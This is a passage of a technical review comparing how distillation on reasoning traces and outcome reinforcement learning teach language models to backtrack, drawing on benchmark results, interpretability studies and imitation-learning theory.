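Two sets of traces can produce very different students even when every trace reaches a correct answer, as Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b and to DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and kept only traces with correct answers. Then they fine-tuned four pretrained models on each set and averaged their scores over MATH500, AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder collection of contest-style problems.

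| Student | DeepSeek-R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Students trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b scored higher every time than those trained on traces from DeepSeek, although the gpt-oss-120b traces were harder to predict. The training loss per token settled at around 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b and at 0.2 to 0.3 for DeepSeek. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 55% for the next token, and 0.25 to about 78%. Training for up to three times as many steps did not close the gap in scores, nor did allowing longer answers at test time.

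The loss was lower on DeepSeek's traces mostly because they contain more routine text, such as simple sums, which the student predicts almost perfectly. Both sets also contain hard-to-predict tokens at points where the reasoning takes a direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in DeepSeek's traces and "Thus" and "yields" in gpt-oss-120b's. The students' average loss on these tokens was fairly similar, at 1.53 for DeepSeek and 1.78 for gpt-oss-120b.

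Li, Xi and colleagues then had a language model label every step. In DeepSeek's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b, so it often dropped an idea before working on it. Steps labelled as verification or backtracking made up under 5% of either set. Those labels are narrower than this report's definitions, which would also count a proposal as backtracking if it abandons an earlier approach.

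Qwen3-8B learned this habit from DeepSeek's traces. It made more of these back-to-back proposals on AIME 2024 after training on those traces than after training on gpt-oss-120b's, and it sometimes proposed a dead end that it had already explored.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that branching caused the damage, because the two teachers differ in many other ways. The team also tested a remedy, which provides better evidence. They ranked DeepSeek's traces by the share of steps containing words like "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively", and trained Qwen3-8B on only the half with the fewest. Its average rose from 57.4 to 59.6, and its AIME 2025 score from 54.0 to 59.1. Training on the half with the most branching gave an average of 56.2. Length doesn't explain the gain, because discarding the longest 20% of traces lowered the average to 54.5.

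Even so, the filter recovered only 2.2 of the 5.3 points between the two teachers. Either counting words is a crude way to find wasteful branching, or something else in the traces of gpt-oss-120b also helps. The result is compatible with the finding that removing keywords does little harm, because here the team used keywords to find traces with a certain pattern and removed those traces whole.

How much an intact sequence matters also depends on the teacher. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace, students of gpt-oss-120b lost more performance than students of DeepSeek, some of which improved. Removing steps does more harm when each step builds on the last. That may also be why Hwang and colleagues could cut the middle out of DeepSeek-R1's traces without visible harm.

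### When the student is small

A small model may not be able to learn from long traces at all. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems. The solutions were either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests were as follows.

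| Training text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 14.8 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 48.9 | 59.2 | 73.0 |
| Short solutions | 19.5 | 34.2 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 54.3 | 59.3 |

Some of these gaps are small, and the averages include AIME, where the 3-billion-parameter student fell short by two problems. The pattern across models is more convincing than any single gap. Including the four Llama students, all five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Teacher size had a less consistent effect. A 72-billion-parameter teacher was worse than a 3-billion-parameter one for three of the five small students and slightly better for the other two.

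Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject. In support of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general model of the same size. The tokens whose rank changed most in training were again stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", so a student can pick up the style of a long trace without being able to carry out the steps. Some long traces still helped the 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than with either kind alone.

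A proposed explanation for the benefit of mixing is that small models learn best from text close to what they would write themselves. The later comparison of two teachers complicates this, because DeepSeek's traces were easier to predict, yet students trained on them did worse. The gap was largest for Llama3.1-8B, which scored 21 points lower with DeepSeek's traces than with the other teacher's. Average loss is therefore a poor way to choose a teacher, though some kind of match between teacher and student may still matter.

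### Whether the form does any work

A student can benefit from the form of a trace even when its content is wrong. At test time the student does its own calculations, which can be right even if those in the training text were wrong. If it has learned to try another approach after a failed check, that can help it regardless of the numbers in the examples. The tolerance of wrong content therefore doesn't show that the student only learns to sound like a reasoning model and that its better answers come from somewhere else.

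The results with shuffled traces are also evidence against the sceptic's view. Students trained on these traces still wrote at length and used the usual vocabulary, but their advantage over the untrained model shrank from about 12 points to 2. This drop doesn't show whether coherent order helps or incoherent order harms, but some of it must be harm, since the student trained entirely on misplaced steps scored nearly ten points below the untrained model.

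An experiment with mazes supports the sceptic better. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm called A*, and the correct path. A second version of the data swapped the logs between problems, so each log recorded a search of a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, models trained with the right logs solved 79.9%, and models trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%. With a different type of training maze, models trained with swapped logs solved 89.1% and those trained with the right logs solved 56.2%. The models trained with swapped logs never wrote a log that was a valid search of the maze they were given.

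The form of the trace raises the score here from 10% to over 80%, but not through the steps that the text appears to describe. Valmeekam and colleagues think the gain depends on consistency. Swapping only some of the logs lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. Consistency may also explain why misplaced steps did so much harm in the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, because a swapped log is irrelevant but coherent from beginning to end, while a mix of steps from different traces is not coherent.

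A model that learned only mazes has no earlier knowledge to draw on, so the result may not carry over to a large pretrained student writing prose. But *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) provides some support from question answering. It found that small pretrained models answered well after training on correct answers paired with incorrect traces, although the traces they wrote were poor.

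In the prose of large reasoning models, checking does seem to go with better steps. When a trace explicitly corrected an earlier statement, Lee and colleagues judged 64% of the original statements and 84% of the replacements to be correct. About 20% of the replacements fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. They did not study distilled students, which may behave differently. Their graphs show how steps connect in the text, not what causes the model to produce its next token. For QwQ-32B on AIME, they compared the links in these graphs with a measure of influence that hides one step and records how the probabilities of a later step change. This measure predicted the links hardly better than the distance between the steps did.

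## How reinforcement learning produces backtracking, and what the base model already had

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on reasoning traces, yet during training it began to write "wait" and start over. DeepSeek presented this as a strategy the model had discovered on its own. But later work found that the base model already wrote some reflective text before reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning on models that don't already write "wait" usually raises their scores without producing it. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach a model when to use behavior it already has, while training on copied traces can also add new behavior.

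### The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The training prompt called for a trace and then an answer, with no instruction to check, reflect or try another approach. DeepSeek kept the prompt this bare to observe what the model would develop by itself. For math problems, the scoring program looked for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases.

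*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the 10,400 updates, and to 86.7% when the most common of several sampled answers counted as the model's answer. On the MATH problems, the model soon reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest difficulty levels, so most of the later gains came from harder problems. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. The traces grew longer throughout training, although nothing in the reward favored length.

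DeepSeek also counted how often ten reflective words chosen by three experts appeared: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Counting these words is a rough measure of backtracking, because "but" and "however" are common in any prose and a longer trace has more of every word. The late surge in "wait" also coincides with a change in the training. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and trace length jumped.

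The best-known example of backtracking in DeepSeek's paper comes from an intermediate version of the model. Working on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model squares both sides twice and arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. But in the printed excerpt, the model next squares both sides again, so the example shows it starting over but not finding a better approach.

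### How a reward for the answer can reinforce a return

A simplified model shows how a reward that ignores the steps can still make one kind of step more common. Suppose that a model working on the Countdown puzzle has reached 18 and 11, from which it cannot make 16. It turns back with probability $q$ and otherwise carries on. Let $p_b$ be its chance of a correct answer if it turns back and $p_n$ its chance if it doesn't. The expected reward is

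$$V = q\,p_b + (1-q)\,p_n.$$

A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score for turning back minus the score for carrying on. The effect of a small change in $z$ on the expected reward is

$$\frac{dV}{dz} = q(1-q)(p_b - p_n).$$

Reinforcement learning moves $z$ in the direction of this slope, and faster where the slope is steeper. Because of the last factor, turning back becomes more likely only if it improves the chance of a correct answer. A behavior the model never shows cannot become more common, because the first factor is then zero. If $p_b$ is 0.5 and $p_n$ is 0, the slope is about 0.005 when the model turns back 1% of the time and about 0.094, or 19 times as steep, when it does so 25% of the time. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this difference but doesn't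 change the direction.) A rare but useful behavior can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then quickly. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues give a similar reason why a Qwen model gained more than a Llama model from the same training on Countdown.

Turning back also uses tokens, and an attempt that hits the length limit before giving an answer gets no accuracy reward. Raising the limit therefore increases $p_b$ on long problems. This may be why "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000, though the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

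A model's responses can grow longer during training without containing more reflection. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace part of this growth to a flaw in GRPO, which divides each attempt's advantage by its length. If two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token attempt but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model's wrong answers gradually get longer.

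When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model wrote much shorter wrong answers and scored about as well. It is unclear how much the flaw affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include the division by length.

### Reflection before any reward

By the argument above, the base model must already have backtracked occasionally. Liu and colleagues checked this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's prompt. They counted reflections using a keyword search and a language model's judgment, and found a fair number.

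In one response about Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. Other examples are weaker. In a trigonometry problem, the model says "Aha!" and introduces a useful identity, but it doesn't abandon any earlier work. Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same questions, which reflected more often than the base model, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. That comparison is hard to interpret because a model may reflect most on the problems it finds hardest.

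The base model may have learned some of this from text written by other companies' models, so "reinforcement learning alone" describes only the last stage of training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from language models. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces.

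To test whether a model needs exposure to traces from reasoning models, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model that has never seen such traces. However, these scores don't show that the model learned to backtrack, and its pretraining text may have contained examples of backtracking anyway, since people also correct themselves in writing.

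The content of pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning improves a model. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts with two small models of its own, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues likewise got little from reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B, but much more after continuing its pretraining on mathematical text. Pretraining on such text may also explain why Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded where DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model had failed.

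*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for reflection even earlier, during pretraining. It tested 40 saved versions of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Each model had to continue either a solution in which another model had planted errors or one of its own wrong attempts, with "Wait," added at the end. Across six datasets, which gave 240 combinations of dataset and saved version, the models corrected at least one planted error in 231 combinations and at least one of their own errors in 154.

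"At least once" is a low bar, because some of the datasets with planted errors have thousands of questions. It is more informative that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. But the study counts every correct answer as reflection, even when the model ignores the flawed solution and solves the problem afresh. The prompt also supplies the word "Wait" at the right moment, so a model that continues well after it may still fail to interrupt itself at the right point without it.

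### Where the word "wait" comes from

RL-trained models rarely write "wait" if their base model almost never used it, which suggests that rewards by themselves don't lead models to invent such interruptions. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how often 120 models and saved versions of models write the word on MATH500. Eighteen of them were trained with reinforcement learning, without prior SFT, from pretrained models that used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 stayed below that threshold, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace the word. When bases without the word were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 of the 14 resulting models began to use it.

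| Model | Training | MATH500 before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | SFT on traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |
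| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

(The first and fourth models started from the same pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. Its score before training differs because the prompts differed.)

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only exception among the 18. It mostly uses "wait" for real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model's pretraining data included reasoning traces, but they can't confirm it.

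OLMo-3 is easier to inspect because its developers released saved versions from every stage of training. The model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then multiplied that rate. It probably also amplified an existing behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since that model's base already wrote "wait" occasionally.

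Reinforcement learning doesn't always make "wait" more frequent, even when the base model already uses it. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the word became slightly rarer. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so the limit does not explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the added word did not improve the answers, so rewarding correct answers did not preserve it.

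When a model still writes "wait" after reinforcement learning, the word can become a better sign that the preceding work contains an error. Kou and colleagues wrote the beginnings of solutions in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and had OLMo-3 continue each. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the faulty beginnings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it did so for 73.7% and 25.4%. False alarms became slightly more common, but the gap grew from 27 to 48 percentage points. This result comes closest to showing that reward improves the timing of checks, though it covers only planted arithmetic errors and one training run.

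These results concern a single word, but a model can backtrack without writing it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had GPT-4o label the behavior itself, counting a passage as backtracking if the model recognizes an error and explicitly revises its method. Such automated labels can mislead. On 60 sentences from OLMo-3, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning according to one automated judge, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to human experts. A second judge agreed with the experts, so automated labels need to be checked against human ones before anyone relies on the trends they show.

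### The pass@k dispute

The objection also applies to reasoning in general, not just to reflection. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. The paper also found that the base models could already sample the solutions that the RL-trained models produced, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce new patterns from the teacher and extend the range of problems the student solves.

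An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 8% to 54%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of its 80 problems, since $1 - 0.9^{64}$ is about 99.9%, while the trained model still solves only 60, about 20 fewer.

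GRPO can cause such losses. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 85% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that group, while training on other problems keeps changing it and can make the rare solution even less likely.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result shows a fixed limit. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a solution being within the base model's range means little unless it appears in a realistic number of attempts. Training that turns a one-in-a-million solution into a routine one has added something of value. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, though, because a solution has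 to pass tests.

The outcome may also depend on how developers choose the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. In principle, practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one from practically zero to a level at which some attempts in a group succeed, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reward. A pass@k comparison after one fixed course of training can't rule out that a curriculum would have this effect.

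As with Qwen2.5-32B, an unsuitable prompt can make the gain from training look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt. With suitable training questions, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% in both cases. Measured with DeepSeek's prompt, the gain is about 32 points, but about 25 of those only recover the accuracy lost by using that prompt.

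The claim about distillation fits the comparison by Hu and colleagues, in which a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead over RL-trained models even with eight attempts per problem. The title of *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) draws the same contrast. However, eight attempts are too few to show the limits of either kind of model.

### Evidence from inside the network

Scores and word counts can't show whether a base model already has the internal mechanisms for a behavior. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested for them by trying to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining. They used nine base models, each paired with a reasoning model derived from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), and four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1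 (1.5 to 32 billion). The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT on traces and then RL.

The method works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each token:

1. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few learned features, sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, the team trains a vector that makes the base model behave in that way when a program adds it to the base model's activations.
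3. The base model then writes the solution while the reasoning model follows along. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the matching vector.

If this hybrid scores as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only the ability to choose when to use them. The measure is the share of the accuracy gap between those two models that the hybrid closes. The three largest RL-trained, distilled and mixed models all started from Qwen2.5-32B, and on MATH500 they compare as follows.

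| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | SFT on traces | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

Across all model sizes and three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models and about 8% for the distilled ones. (The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average of two of the three tests.) For the RL-trained models, the program changed only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, and a randomly chosen category closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, so disturbing the model is not enough to explain the gains, and the content of the vectors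 matters. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms or adds new ones.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. A hybrid may fail only because a dozen vectors can't reproduce a large change in style, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be the cause. Even the successful hybrids get a good deal of help from a fully trained reasoning model, which determines at every token whether to intervene.

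The result is also weaker evidence about backtracking than it first seems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is one of the models in which Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait", with four occurrences in 2.4 million tokens. The hybrids may reproduce the RL-trained models so well partly because those models write little of the kind of reflection that distilled models copy from DeepSeek-R1.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking directly in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, though only in a distilled model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. In the base model's activations, they found a direction (a fixed pattern of numbers) that made the distilled model backtrack when added to its activations, but did not have this effect on the base model. Simple properties of individual tokens don't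 explain the effect, and Ward and colleagues suspect that several such directions work together.

The base model already represented something that the distilled model came to use as a signal for backtracking, but the base model had no working link from that signal to the behavior. This agrees with what Venhoff and colleagues found for the same pair of models, where adding vectors to the base model closed almost none of the gap. The two papers' titles seem to disagree about whether distillation creates anything new, but their results are compatible if distillation creates a new link from an existing representation to backtracking.

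### What each training adds

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two kinds of training on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reports higher scores from copying traces. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The distilled model scored 72.6% and 57.2%. *s1* lists a lower AIME score for the distilled model, 58.3%, but this is still higher than the RL-trained model's score.

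With the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base, the order was reversed, and reinforcement learning alone did better than copying a small set of traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, reached 77.9% on AIME 2024. The warm-up on a few thousand copied traces achieved about 70% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain, bringing the base model to 59.0%, and further reinforcement learning brought it to 74.0%.

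Both kinds of training therefore draw on abilities the base model already has, but in different ways. Outcome RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and it adds reliability and probably better timing. Copying can teach the student steps that would almost never occur in its own attempts, if another model has already learned to produce them. In DeepSeek's case, that other model acquired its skill largely through reinforcement learning.

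## Why copying and reward can teach different kinds of backtracking

A student that copies traces practises recovering from its teacher's mistakes, but at test time it has to recover from its own. In the Countdown trace, the search reaches 18 and 11, fails to make 16 and returns to 11, 22 and 18. Training on many such traces teaches the student to return from similar dead ends. On a new puzzle, however, it might miscalculate 96 − 78 as 28, and every later step would then rely on a wrong number. A search program doesn't make arithmetic errors, so its traces contain no examples of recovering from them. Outcome RL trains on the model's own attempts, including its errors, and can reward an attempt that recovers from one.

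### How small errors add up

This problem is older than language models. Imitation learning trains a program, the learner, to act like an expert, using records of the situations the expert met and the actions it took. SFT is the simplest form, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's own actions affect which situations it meets next. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, which the training records don't cover, and the learner then makes more mistakes.

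They showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

At each of the $T$ steps, the learner has a chance of at most about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake, and it may then incur the maximum loss per step for up to $T$ steps. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra loss can be as high as 10.

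Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show this quadratic growth. For the same values of $T$ and $\varepsilon$, their exact formula for one sequence-prediction task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner on everything and repeats. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in its own situations, the bound becomes

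$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 10. (The learner may find it harder to reach an error rate of 0.001 in its own situations than in the expert's.) But $u$ is small only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If it can't, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

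### When copying is safer than the bound suggests

The quadratic bound uses only the error rate per step, but the usual SFT loss controls more than that. Summed over a trace, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the whole trace. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) used this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* to show that the penalty can be much milder. A student whose complete traces have nearly the same distribution as the teacher's rarely gets into unfamiliar situations.

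Their simplest result is for a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. Let the student choose from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the teacher's, and let the total reward for a task lie between 0 and $R$. After $n$ copied traces, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

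The task length $T$ does not appear in the formula. If only the final answer counts, $R$ is 1 regardless of the trace's length. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

A teacher that is a language model samples its tokens, so it may act differently each time it meets the same situation. The student's shortfall then shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ traces. If every step has its own reward, the number of traces the student needs can still grow with $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the task, but if only the answer counts, that number again does not depend on $T$.

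These results assume that the student uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that it can represent the teacher's behavior. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can improve on copying by having the teacher correct the student in situations the student itself reaches.

A small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions distillation into a weaker model as one such case, and shows that errors can then build up with length again. The paper uses squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In some problems, next-token training picks a student whose distance from the teacher is about $T$ times that of the best available student, where $T$ is the number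 of steps. Ignoring constants, with 100 steps a possible distance of 0.001 becomes 0.1.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness, even if it uses the student's own text. On-policy training therefore isn't guaranteed to fix the problem when the student is too small. This fits the finding by Li, Yue and colleagues that models with up to 3 billion parameters learned less from long traces than from short solutions, though the models' lack of knowledge could also explain that finding.

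### A graph where reward teaches the way back

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, construct a case in which reward teaches a model to backtrack and copying does not. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome RL.) They treat a trace as a walk through a graph. The start leads to a fork with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds", each a pair of nodes connected by $L$ parallel edges. The model can turn around inside a branch, but it has to go all the way back to the fork to try another.

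The model chooses its next edge based only on the edge it just crossed and the direction of that crossing. Pretraining teaches it the map, so at first it chooses each available edge with equal probability. With $L = 5$, a node at the end of a diamond has five edges back across the diamond and one edge leading away, so the model leaves the diamond with probability 1/6.

For SFT, Wei and Kim use only the shortest paths from the start to the ends of the branches. These paths always lead away from the fork, so the model learns to keep moving away from it. No example shows the model moving back towards the fork, so its probabilities for those moves stay as they were after pretraining. When the model is returning from a wrong ending and reaches the end of a diamond nearest the fork, it continues towards the fork with probability 1/6. Otherwise it re-enters the diamond, and because it is now moving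 away from the fork, it goes straight back to the wrong ending, as it learned to do in SFT. To get out, it has to pass all $K$ diamonds without such a reversal, so the expected time grows exponentially with $K$.

In outcome RL, the reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. Every attempt continues until it reaches the target, so only the total step penalty differs between attempts. Early in training, this signal can be misleading in the middle of a branch, because a model moving towards the fork may be returning from a wrong ending or may have accidentally turned around on its way to the right one. As training makes accidental turns rare, moving towards the fork indicates that the model has already tried the branch, so the reward favors going all the way back to the fork.

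Ignoring constant factors, the RL-trained model takes $WK$ steps to find the target and the SFT model takes $W L^K$. With $W = 3$, $K = 3$ and $L = 5$, that gives 9 steps for the RL-trained model and 375 for the SFT model. Solving the equations exactly gives expected values of 36 and about 3,180 steps. In a simulation with $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the RL-trained model's step count fell to 900, while the formula gives over 450 billion steps for the SFT model.

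This gap arises because the SFT model saw only shortest paths. The student models in s1 and DeepSeek's distillation instead copied traces with many checks and backtracks, as do models trained on depth-first search traces. Wei and Kim's Theorem 5 shows that if a fresh copy of the pretrained model receives SFT on the RL-trained model's traces, its expected search time is again of the order of $WK$. SFT can therefore teach efficient backtracking if the examples contain it. Even without such examples, the SFT model's search time falls to the order of $WKL$, or 45 in the small example, if a program prevents it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction.

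In the graph of Theorem 5, the student and the teacher have the same dead ends, so the student can't make a mistake that its teacher never met. Recognizing a dead end also takes no judgment, since the end of a branch has only one way out, and the search stops automatically at the target. The theorem therefore doesn't show that imitated backtracking works as well in a real model. In Countdown, the model itself has to compare 29 with 16, and in a proof it may have to find a faulty step many lines back.

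The graph also makes RL's task easier because the model can always reach the target eventually, whereas a real model may never solve a hard problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a maximum length but no length penalty. Wei and Kim expect a maximum length to have the same effect as a penalty, but they don't prove it.

### Learning to correct one's own answers

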